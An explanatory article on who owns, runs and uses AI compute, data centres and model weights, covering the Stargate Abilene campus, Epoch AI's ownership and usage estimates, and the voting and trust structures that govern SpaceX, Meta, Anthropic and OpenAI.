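# Private and informal control over AI compute, data centres and model weights

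## What does it mean to control AI compute, data centres or model weights?

Private and informal control over AI is the power that particular people and companies hold over advanced AI without any public decision to give it to them. It covers the chips that do the computing, the data centres that house and power the chips, and the trained models. Private companies own most of these, but the owner is not always the one who decides what happens to them, because a large data centre depends on many leases, loans and service contracts, and because some employees and suppliers can do things with a model or a machine that no contract allows.

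Researchers discuss this kind of control as a catastrophic risk because a small group that controls enough capable AI might not need the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation seizing power has so far required. The group might also use these systems to do harm on a very large scale before anyone outside it could object.

### The three assets

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed.

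Training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes more compute than any other step in building one. It produces the model weights, a file of numbers that encodes what the model has learned. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. A developer with the weights can run many copies of the model at once and can alter it through further training.

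Model weights can be used only when they are loaded onto chips, and the models of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) need many chips. In DCD's *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), a feature in a data-centre trade magazine, OpenAI's head of compute planning, Joel Morris, explains that some models will not run at all below a minimum number of servers. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could not run it without access to that many servers.

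Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that run specialised AI hardware and have a common hardware owner or facility operator. The company that owns the chips need not run the building. The site needs a very large supply of electricity, and chillers to remove the heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the chillers as so big that analysts can find a site from satellite images and estimate its capacity.

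### Seven separate powers

To "control" one of these assets can mean any of the following:

- Own: sell the asset, pledge it to a lender, keep what it earns.
- Operate: run it from day to day, with the keys, passwords and repair staff that this takes.
- Allocate: decide whose work gets the capacity, how much of it and in what order.
- Use: run one's own training or inference on it.
- Look inside: see what the machines are doing, or examine a model and the records of its use.
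- Switch off: cut the power, the network connection or the customer's account.
- Copy: make a second working version, which in practice is possible only with weights.

A party can have one of these without the others. An owner who has leased out a building for fifteen years cannot use it during the lease. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes independent evaluators of AI models as able to look and warn but not to stop anything. The paper also separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, and a working off switch provides only this kind. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to make decisions about the system.

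### One campus, many hands

Stargate is the data-centre programme of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Its flagship campus is in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the campus's eight buildings hold the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100 chips, that the computing equipment alone draws 824 megawatts, and that the campus cost $31.2 billion.

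The land belongs to Lancium, a former cryptocurrency miner backed by the investment group Blackstone. Lancium leased it to Crusoe, a developer that also began in cryptocurrency. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings. The money comes from a $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure, which Crusoe (2025) extended to the full campus. Most of that sum is debt, as DCD reports two JPMorgan loans totalling $9.6 billion. A construction lender has little say while the borrower pays, but it usually gains a great deal of control if the borrower defaults.

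Oracle rents the buildings for fifteen years, owns the Nvidia chips inside them and runs the chips as a cloud service for OpenAI. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, describes the tenant only as a Fortune 100 hyperscaler (one of the largest data-centre owners, a group that includes Oracle, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft). It does not mention that OpenAI uses the campus.

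Allocation happens at two levels. Oracle chose the customer, and within OpenAI, Morris's team matches chips to products. Oracle was first in talks with Elon Musk's company xAI for the initial 200 megawatts, but Musk withdrew to build a site in Memphis and OpenAI stepped in. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so the plan was for Oracle to lease the capacity to Microsoft, which would pass it on to OpenAI. DCD understands that Microsoft is no longer part of this arrangement. That would have ended whatever say Microsoft had as intermediary, without requiring any physical change to the site.

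It is harder for outsiders to tell who can inspect or copy a model. OpenAI's weights have to be on Oracle's servers while the models run, so what Oracle's staff could see or take depends on encryption and access rules.

Electricity involves two more parties, the utility AEP and ERCOT, the state's grid operator. Slides that Lancium filed with the Texas utility commission show that both approved a 1,200-megawatt grid connection. The campus also has its own gas plant of about 350 megawatts, which Oracle has described as a backup, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). The plant can supply less than half of the power that the computing equipment draws.

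Crusoe could therefore switch off all or most of Abilene through the buildings, Oracle through the servers, and the utility through the grid. The law is clearest about the grid. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires utilities to have a means of cutting power to large loads when the grid runs short, but only for loads that connected after 31 December 2025. On Epoch AI's timeline, two Abilene buildings were already running by then, so the requirement may not cover them. In July 2026 the state's utility commission went further at another Texas site, ordering that a planned 260-megawatt data centre in Armstrong County disconnect fully within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. Crusoe objected that such shutdowns damage servers and lose data, but the commission answered that the grid's needs come first, as White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data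 centers* recounts.

At other sites, fewer parties share control. At Milam County, also in Texas, a SoftBank subsidiary is building the data centre, will operate it and plans to supply most of its electricity, while SoftBank is to own the hardware, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). OpenAI remains the user. This arrangement gives fewer outsiders the power to obstruct the site, whether for good or bad reasons.

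### Formal and informal control

A person or organisation has formal control when a law, company charter, contract or public office gives them the power to decide, and someone can review that power under the same rules. They have informal control when their power to decide in practice comes from dependence, personal ties, physical access or discretion that no one reviews.

The Armstrong County order is a clear example of formal control. The commission heard objections, gave reasons, and required the companies to return for a review three to five years later. Nvidia's reported role in Abilene is much harder to classify. According to Bloomberg, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the campus in early 2026, and Crusoe looked for another tenant. Despite the headline, only the expansion was cancelled. Nvidia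 then reportedly gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped to court Meta, so that the new buildings would hold its chips rather than those of its rival AMD. The deposit is an ordinary contract, but no rule gives Nvidia influence over what a future tenant installs. That influence comes from its money and market position.

The evidence for that episode is thin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), Oracle called the coverage of the site false, while a Bloomberg reporter maintained that the expansion lease was off but confirmed that the wider programme was on track. Microsoft, not Meta, eventually took the expansion. Nvidia still seems to be interested in the site. It will reportedly invest up to $3 billion in Lancium, the landlord (Jaiswal, *Nvidia to invest up to $3 billion in Stargate data center developer*, 2026), though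 such an investment need not give it any say over tenants.

Three invented cases help to find where the line runs.

Control can be formal even when only one person holds it. A founder with most of the votes in an AI company has formal control because the charter grants it, the founder exercises it by electing directors, and a court can hear a complaint about its abuse. This control is also entirely personal, because the founder alone decides and the other shareholders together cannot outvote the founder. The founder probably has some informal control too, since employees who know that the founder can replace the board may carry out a request before any board has considered it.

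A landlord who can end a data-centre lease on thirty days' notice has a modest formal right, but it gives the landlord much greater informal leverage if the tenant would need a long time to replace the building. At Abilene, about sixteen months passed between the start of land clearing and the full operation of the first building, according to Epoch AI's timeline. A tenant starting afresh at that pace would be without the capacity for some fifteen months. To avoid this, it might pay more rent or give way on an unrelated matter, such as which customers it serves. Economists use the term hold-up for extracting concessions from a partner who cannot quickly replace what you supply. The landlord would have less leverage if the tenant had spare capacity elsewhere. A lease as long as Oracle's largely removes the leverage, provided that the termination clauses don't let the landlord end it early.

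An engineer who can access a model's weights through an unlogged account has only informal control over them. The job may entitle the engineer to maintain the servers, but not to take the model. The engineer can still take it, and the company might never find out who did. If the company started logging every access and requiring a second person's approval, the engineer would keep the same skills and job title but lose most of this power, because it came from the lack of such checks.

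"Formal" and "informal" thus describe particular powers, and one person can hold some of each. Capture means that practical control has passed to someone who was not meant to hold it under the formal rules, and neither label is enough to establish that this has happened. The engineer who steals the weights and the landlord who ends up choosing the tenant's customers have both captured control in this sense. The founder has not, because the charter was meant to give the founder that control.

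Rosenbacke and colleagues define "control" more strictly, as an effective capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time, with accountability for failing to do so. By that standard, the engineer controls nothing. This definition suits an inquiry into good oversight, but it is less useful for working out who could misuse these assets, because people can have power over them without being accountable to anyone.

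### Withholding compute and recalling weights

The engineer's case would be quite different if it involved chips instead of weights. A chip busy with one job is unavailable for another, and whoever holds it can refuse a customer or unplug the rack. Sastry and colleagues call this ability to deny access excludability. They contrast compute with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can share easily and use without leaving less for anyone else. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) likewise classes frontier compute as highly rival, whereas copying information does not diminish it.

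Exclusion from compute is imperfect, and Sastry and colleagues list diversion and evasion among the obstacles to any policy that relies on it. But the party that controls the chips can refuse access, restore it and later refuse it again, and a court or regulator that overrules a refusal can restore the customer's access.

A developer can also withhold weights at first, by keeping the file on guarded servers and letting customers send requests to the model without receiving the file. Garrido-Merchán counts such technical gating as an instrument of governance on a par with formal rules. A single copy outside the guarded servers defeats it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice that it has happened. A court can order the holder to delete the copy, but no inspection can prove that no other copy exists. The holder can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards,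 and the developer cannot correct or shut down a version that runs on someone else's machines.

Copying a model's weights does not take them away from the owner, so the effect on the concentration of power depends on who gets the copy. If the weights leak to everyone, a few people no longer have exclusive access to the model's capabilities, though the leak creates other dangers. If only one more person or group secretly gets a copy, nearly everyone else is still excluded, and the weights have a new holder whom no regulator knows about.

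If someone steals a model's weights, the owner or a government can still withhold the compute needed to run the copy. This is a serious obstacle for an individual with the weights of a frontier model, but a weaker one for a company or state that already has the servers, because stealing the weights lets it skip the training run, the most compute-intensive part of making the model.

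## Who owns, runs and uses AI compute today?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Governments and universities once held a much larger share of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

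The companies that use the most compute for frontier AI are a different group from those that own the most. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they depend on, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Chip makers do not consistently publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore estimates the number sold, mostly from the makers' revenue and average chip prices, and then attributes the chips to owners.

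Nvidia's chips make up most of the total, and Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each customer's share, and Epoch AI checks their estimates against the companies' capital spending. Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed flat in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even as Meta spent heavily on AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

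A smaller adjustment allows for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less per chip than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips than they would if chips were divided in proportion to spending.

Epoch AI uses different evidence for other owners. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, reports its power capacity to investors, and Epoch AI infers from this that CoreWeave has about 850,000 H100-equivalents. Google and Amazon design some chips for themselves, and Epoch AI counts these as owned by the company that designed them.

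The estimates cover chips that makers have delivered, including those not yet installed, but exclude Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. It also lacks a full breakdown of the buyers who hold about a quarter of Nvidia's compute, though it thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of that quarter. On 15 April 2026, the day after it published the 71% figure, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its treatment of Oracle that had inflated the world total by about 5%. If the 71% was calculated from the inflated total, the hyperscalers' share is nearer 75%.

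Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "ownership" loosely, without strict legal or financial criteria. It assigns all of Colossus 2, a very large data centre in Tennessee, to xAI, now part of SpaceX, although outside investors own some of it. It also ignores any claims lenders have on the chips. Its figures are therefore a fair guide to which companies have the most hardware, but they don't reliably show who would win a dispute over a particular site.

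### China's share

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. The New York Times, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, reported that China's capacity grew from 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to about 1.16 million at the end of 2025, an almost fivefold increase in two years. China's share still fell because capacity in the rest of the world grew faster.

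These figures exclude computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. They also exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate brings China's total to about 1.8 million, or 9% of a world total of some 20 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a similar estimate, made from customs records in October 2026, that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. This estimate counts chips by location, regardless of who owns them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put China's share higher, at 15%, but it used data on supercomputers rather than chip sales.

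Chinese manufacturing is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The ranges come from a simulation that repeatedly samples the uncertain inputs, and Epoch AI gives each range a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The table shows each developer's share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time, a total explained below.

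| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of running compute | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | Meta |
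| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis of the four largest. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI's fleet grew. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, which is close to the capacity-based estimate.

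The figure for Anthropic relies largely on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. A competitor's estimate deserves some suspicion, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it, but the memo may also be wrong.

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind accounts for 46% of Google's running AI compute. Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI estimates that 69%, or 3.42 million, were running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and that DeepMind's research and consumer products account for 57% of the other half, but concedes that these two percentages involve a good deal of guesswork. Meta's AI compute is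 hard to divide for the same reason, because roughly half of its chips are used to select posts and advertisements for its social networks, and Meta does not publish the split.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute because the hardware costs far more than they earn. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits and perhaps beyond what they could raise from investors. The Abilene campus cost nearly twice OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025. The hyperscalers now spend most of the large profits from their older businesses on data centres and equipment. Renting lets a developer grow without first raising the money to build a campus, but leaves it dependent on its provider.

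The cloud company usually both owns and runs the machines. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic is probably its only user. If so, about two-fifths of Anthropic's compute was at this one Amazon site.

It is sometimes unclear whether compute should be attributed to an AI developer or to the cloud company that runs its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, which may use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI uses directly. Epoch AI excludes this compute from OpenAI's total because OpenAI cannot move it to research and has received none of the revenue since April 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through similar services, but Anthropic pays for the compute, so Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. Counting this compute differently could change either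 developer's total by 10% to 25%.

A data centre's user can also change while its owner stays the same. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. Based on December 2025 figures, the deal would have given Anthropic, a competitor, the use of about half of SpaceXAI's compute.

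### Comparing the two shares

The five medians add up to 6.13 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of the 20 million that makers had sold by the end of 2025. The comparison is unfair, because the developers' figures count only chips in operation, while the sales figure includes chips not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the total in operation at 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two.

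If 16 million were running, the five developers used 38% of the world's AI compute, a little over half of the 71% that the five largest owners held. If 12 million were running, the result is 51%, but this overstates their share because a longer delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. Reducing the estimates for those two companies' laboratories accordingly lowers the total to about 47%. Epoch AI likewise concludes that the five probably had less than half.

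The five developers would together have 27% of the 16 million if each were at the bottom of its range, and 55% if each were at the top. Neither is likely, because the estimates would all have to be wrong in the same direction.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.93 million of the 6.13 million, so other companies own nearly half of the compute that the five developers use. Most of the world's remaining compute probably goes to recommendation systems, smaller AI developers, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and AI for other fields such as biology and robotics.

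The largest AI companies could still obtain some of that remainder. Google was running about 1.8 million H100-equivalents that DeepMind did not use, which is more than OpenAI's whole estimated fleet. Google could give DeepMind some of this by accepting slower growth in its other businesses, and the part that serves cloud customers would become available as contracts ended. Meta made a similar shift in late 2025, when it began to favour frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reserve, so to expand they must find suppliers willing to sell or rent them compute, as they have managed to do so far.

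### A concentration index for owners

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. It equals 10,000 if one company has everything and approaches zero if thousands of companies each have a little.

Google's 25% share adds 625 points to the index. Meta's 2.31 million H100-equivalents are 11.5% of the world total and add 132. That leaves about 34.5% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together, which would add 397 points if their shares were equal, or about 650 if one nearly matched Google and the other two held 5% each. CoreWeave and SpaceX add roughly 26 between them, and the remaining owners add at most another hundred or so. The index for owners is therefore between about 1,200 and 1,500, the same as if seven or eight companies held equal shares.

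The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, is above 1,800. Ownership of AI compute is below that threshold, but the result depends on how the market is defined. Counting only the five frontier developers and their shares of the 6.13 million they use together gives 2,220, although the index for five companies cannot be below 2,000. Using their shares of all running compute gives only 325, which is a minimum because nobody has worked out who uses the other 62%.

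The index has more serious faults as a measure of control. It did not change when Anthropic took over Colossus 1, because the owner stayed the same. It barely reflects Nvidia, which sells most of the chips but keeps few. It also ignores how much a given user depends on a given owner. A decision by Amazon could deprive Anthropic of a large part of its capacity, whatever the value of the index. The calculation is evidence against the fear that a single company already owns enough hardware to exclude everyone else. Even Google would need several competitors to cooperate.

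### Where the developers' shares are heading

OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold, from about 209,000 to 1.19 million. The world's stock roughly tripled, so both companies increased their shares, to a combined 18% of running compute by December.

Epoch AI considers what would happen if this continued. If the two developers started with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their own every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would grow by a third a year and pass 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's chip production allowed. To keep quadrupling it, they would need global spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically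 accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, the developers' compute would have to grow more slowly.

The estimates of use end in December 2025, but later figures are available for capacity and spending. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, which is somewhat slower than the illustration assumes. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a cloud bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025.

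If compute rises in step with spending, Anthropic's share of the world total will double in under twenty months and OpenAI's in almost five years. These times are rough estimates at best, and the evidence is much stronger for the direction of change than for its speed, because the amount of compute a dollar buys varies. Newer chips deliver more computing per dollar, but rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic may be paying SpaceX well above the usual rate.

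If the two companies came to use 80% of the world's AI compute, they would still be renting it unless they also began to buy. Both are reportedly interested in buying, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Epoch AI has so far counted all of those chips as Google's, and will have to revise its method as they go to outside buyers. The quantities are no longer small. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, a tenth of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

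## How can a few people come to control an AI company?

Whether a company owns its chips or rents them, very few people in it usually decide how to use them. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff and the budget. Someone who controls one of these steps can usually control the later ones. Elon Musk at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta hold special shares that let them control the election of directors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had no such shares when the board dismissed him in 2023, but he got his job back because staff and investors would not accept the decision.

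### Shares with extra votes

A super-voting share carries more votes than an ordinary one. Suppose that a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company, that each of the founder's shares carries *k* votes, and that every other share carries one. The founder has *kx* votes against 1 − *x* for everyone else. That is a majority when *kx* > 1 − *x*, which is the same as

*x* > 1/(*k* + 1).

At ten votes a share, the founder needs more than one eleventh of the equity, or 9.1%. At twenty votes, 4.8% is enough.

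These shares suit AI companies because the companies need far more money than their founders have. A founder who owns 40% of a company in ordinary shares lacks a majority of the votes. If the founder's shares carried ten votes each, the company could issue 3.4 new ordinary shares for every existing share before the founder lost that majority. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

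SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares ten. In April, Musk had about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). He would have had 88% of the votes if all his shares had carried ten votes and everyone else's one. The difference is probably because other insiders also held Class B shares or some of Musk's were Class A. The formula gives the minimum a founder needs, which rises when other people hold super-voting shares.

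Semafor put Musk's share of the votes at 85% when SpaceX published a later prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts his share after the offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their full option to buy extra shares. SpaceX later announced that they had, so the lower figure should apply.

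The Class B shareholders also have the right to elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk keeps this power as long as he holds more than half of the Class B votes, whatever his share of the total equity. If Class B shrank to 8% of the equity, he could choose most of the directors with just over 4%, less than half of what the formula requires. Since directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, removing Musk from that job requires the support of directors he can replace.

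Nasdaq, where SpaceX trades, treats a company as "controlled" when one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, and it does not have to let independent directors decide executives' pay and choose board candidates. SpaceX told investors that it intended to use such exemptions.

Shortly before the offering, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wrote to SpaceX to object that buyers of Class A shares would have little or no say (CII, 2026). The letter also mentions a bylaw on arbitration and on where shareholders may sue. If shareholders must go to arbitration, a private arbitrator rather than a judge will hear their complaints about how Musk uses his votes.

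Meta has a similar design. In 2025 Zuckerberg held about 61% of its votes with 13–14% of its equity, as expected for someone who holds nearly all of the shares that carry ten votes each. These figures may have changed since. According to a Fortune headline beside Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Meta created a new class of stock after Zuckerberg told its directors that he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions.

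Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX each hold roughly half of the votes or more. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Meta and SpaceX together owned about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The companies are rivals, and nothing suggests that the four men act together.

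### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, separates votes from ownership. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. One Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven of the company's founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. Public investors buy Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of those votes.

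Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can direct the Class F share, because each has one vote inside Founder LLC. Dario Amodei therefore cannot direct it alone. If the members do not reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, so the outcome depends on the ordinary shareholders.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for the seven founders that add up to 1.70 billion Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion, so the founders own about a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2%. To keep a majority through super-voting shares, they would then need more than 49 votes a share. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote regardless of how much they give away or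 how much new stock Anthropic issues.

The founders' majority can expire. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes most of Anthropic's directors through a single Class T share. The trust has five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in the company. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders effectively choose the other three.

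An Associated Press report, relayed by HeadTopics as *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, describes a weaker majority for Anthropic's trust. The trust elects three directors outright and nominates a fourth, who could break a tie between the trust's directors and the founders'. But it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth director, and the Associated Press expected the founders to control that committee.

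Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the committee that nominates the company's directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Nasdaq's rules normally leave nominations to independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company because a trust elects most of its board, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains. The exemption lets Amodei help decide who fills the seat on which the trust's majority depends.

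A vacant board seat can concentrate control, just as a formal rule can. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026, before the listing, the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the board. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly.

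The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it would have to act through the directors it elects. The trust's independence also depends on its trustees. The founders helped to select the first ones, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). When the company listed, the four trustees were a global-health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist.

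### When founders and employees can override the trust

As well as influencing a seat, the founders can dissolve the trust. According to NPR, all seven co-founders must agree, and so must a majority of shareholders with voting rights, in a vote. Four founders can direct the Class F share in an ordinary vote, but any one founder can block the dissolution. NPR doesn't mention any requirement that the trustees have done something wrong.

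Anthropic's Class E shares let employees other than the founders vote on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. He concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School made a similar point to NPR, giving the example of a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model for more tests.

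NPR does not specify how the votes count. The founders could win the shareholder vote alone if their 50.1% counted in full. But Mowshowitz and Tallarita both include the employees, which suggests that the founders need their votes too. Either way, public investors cannot dissolve the trust against the founders' wishes.

Investors used to have more power over Anthropic's trust. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described a kill switch that let a supermajority of the company's investors end the trust. Loops found no such mechanism in the charter of the time and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public. The new arrangement protects the trust better from outside investors, but leaves it exposed to the people whose decisions it is most likely to question.

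### OpenAI's two boards

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business, in which no founder has a majority of votes. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation holds this power under an agreement with California's attorney general. It owns 26% of the business, which became a public benefit corporation under the foundation in October 2025. As a nonprofit, the foundation has no shareholders, so investors don't elect its own directors.

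Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In their foundation role, they would have to judge decisions they had helped make for the company. To replace the company's board over a safety failure, they would have to remove colleagues and perhaps themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals but worries that directors who sit on both boards will find the potential profits hard to ignore.

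A few members of the OpenAI foundation's board do not have a vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Normally, though, an internal group assesses each model and makes a recommendation, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release.

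The agreement may not last. One critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the terms if its structure kept it from getting a good price for its shares. That is speculation, and OpenAI has since delayed its plans to go public.

### OpenAI in 2023 and Tesla in 2024

OpenAI's earlier board had an even clearer legal right to decide, but it could not keep Altman out after dismissing him. The directors governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and no shareholder could outvote them. They dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of compute, which had offered to hire them. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He got his job back four days after the dismissal,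 and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

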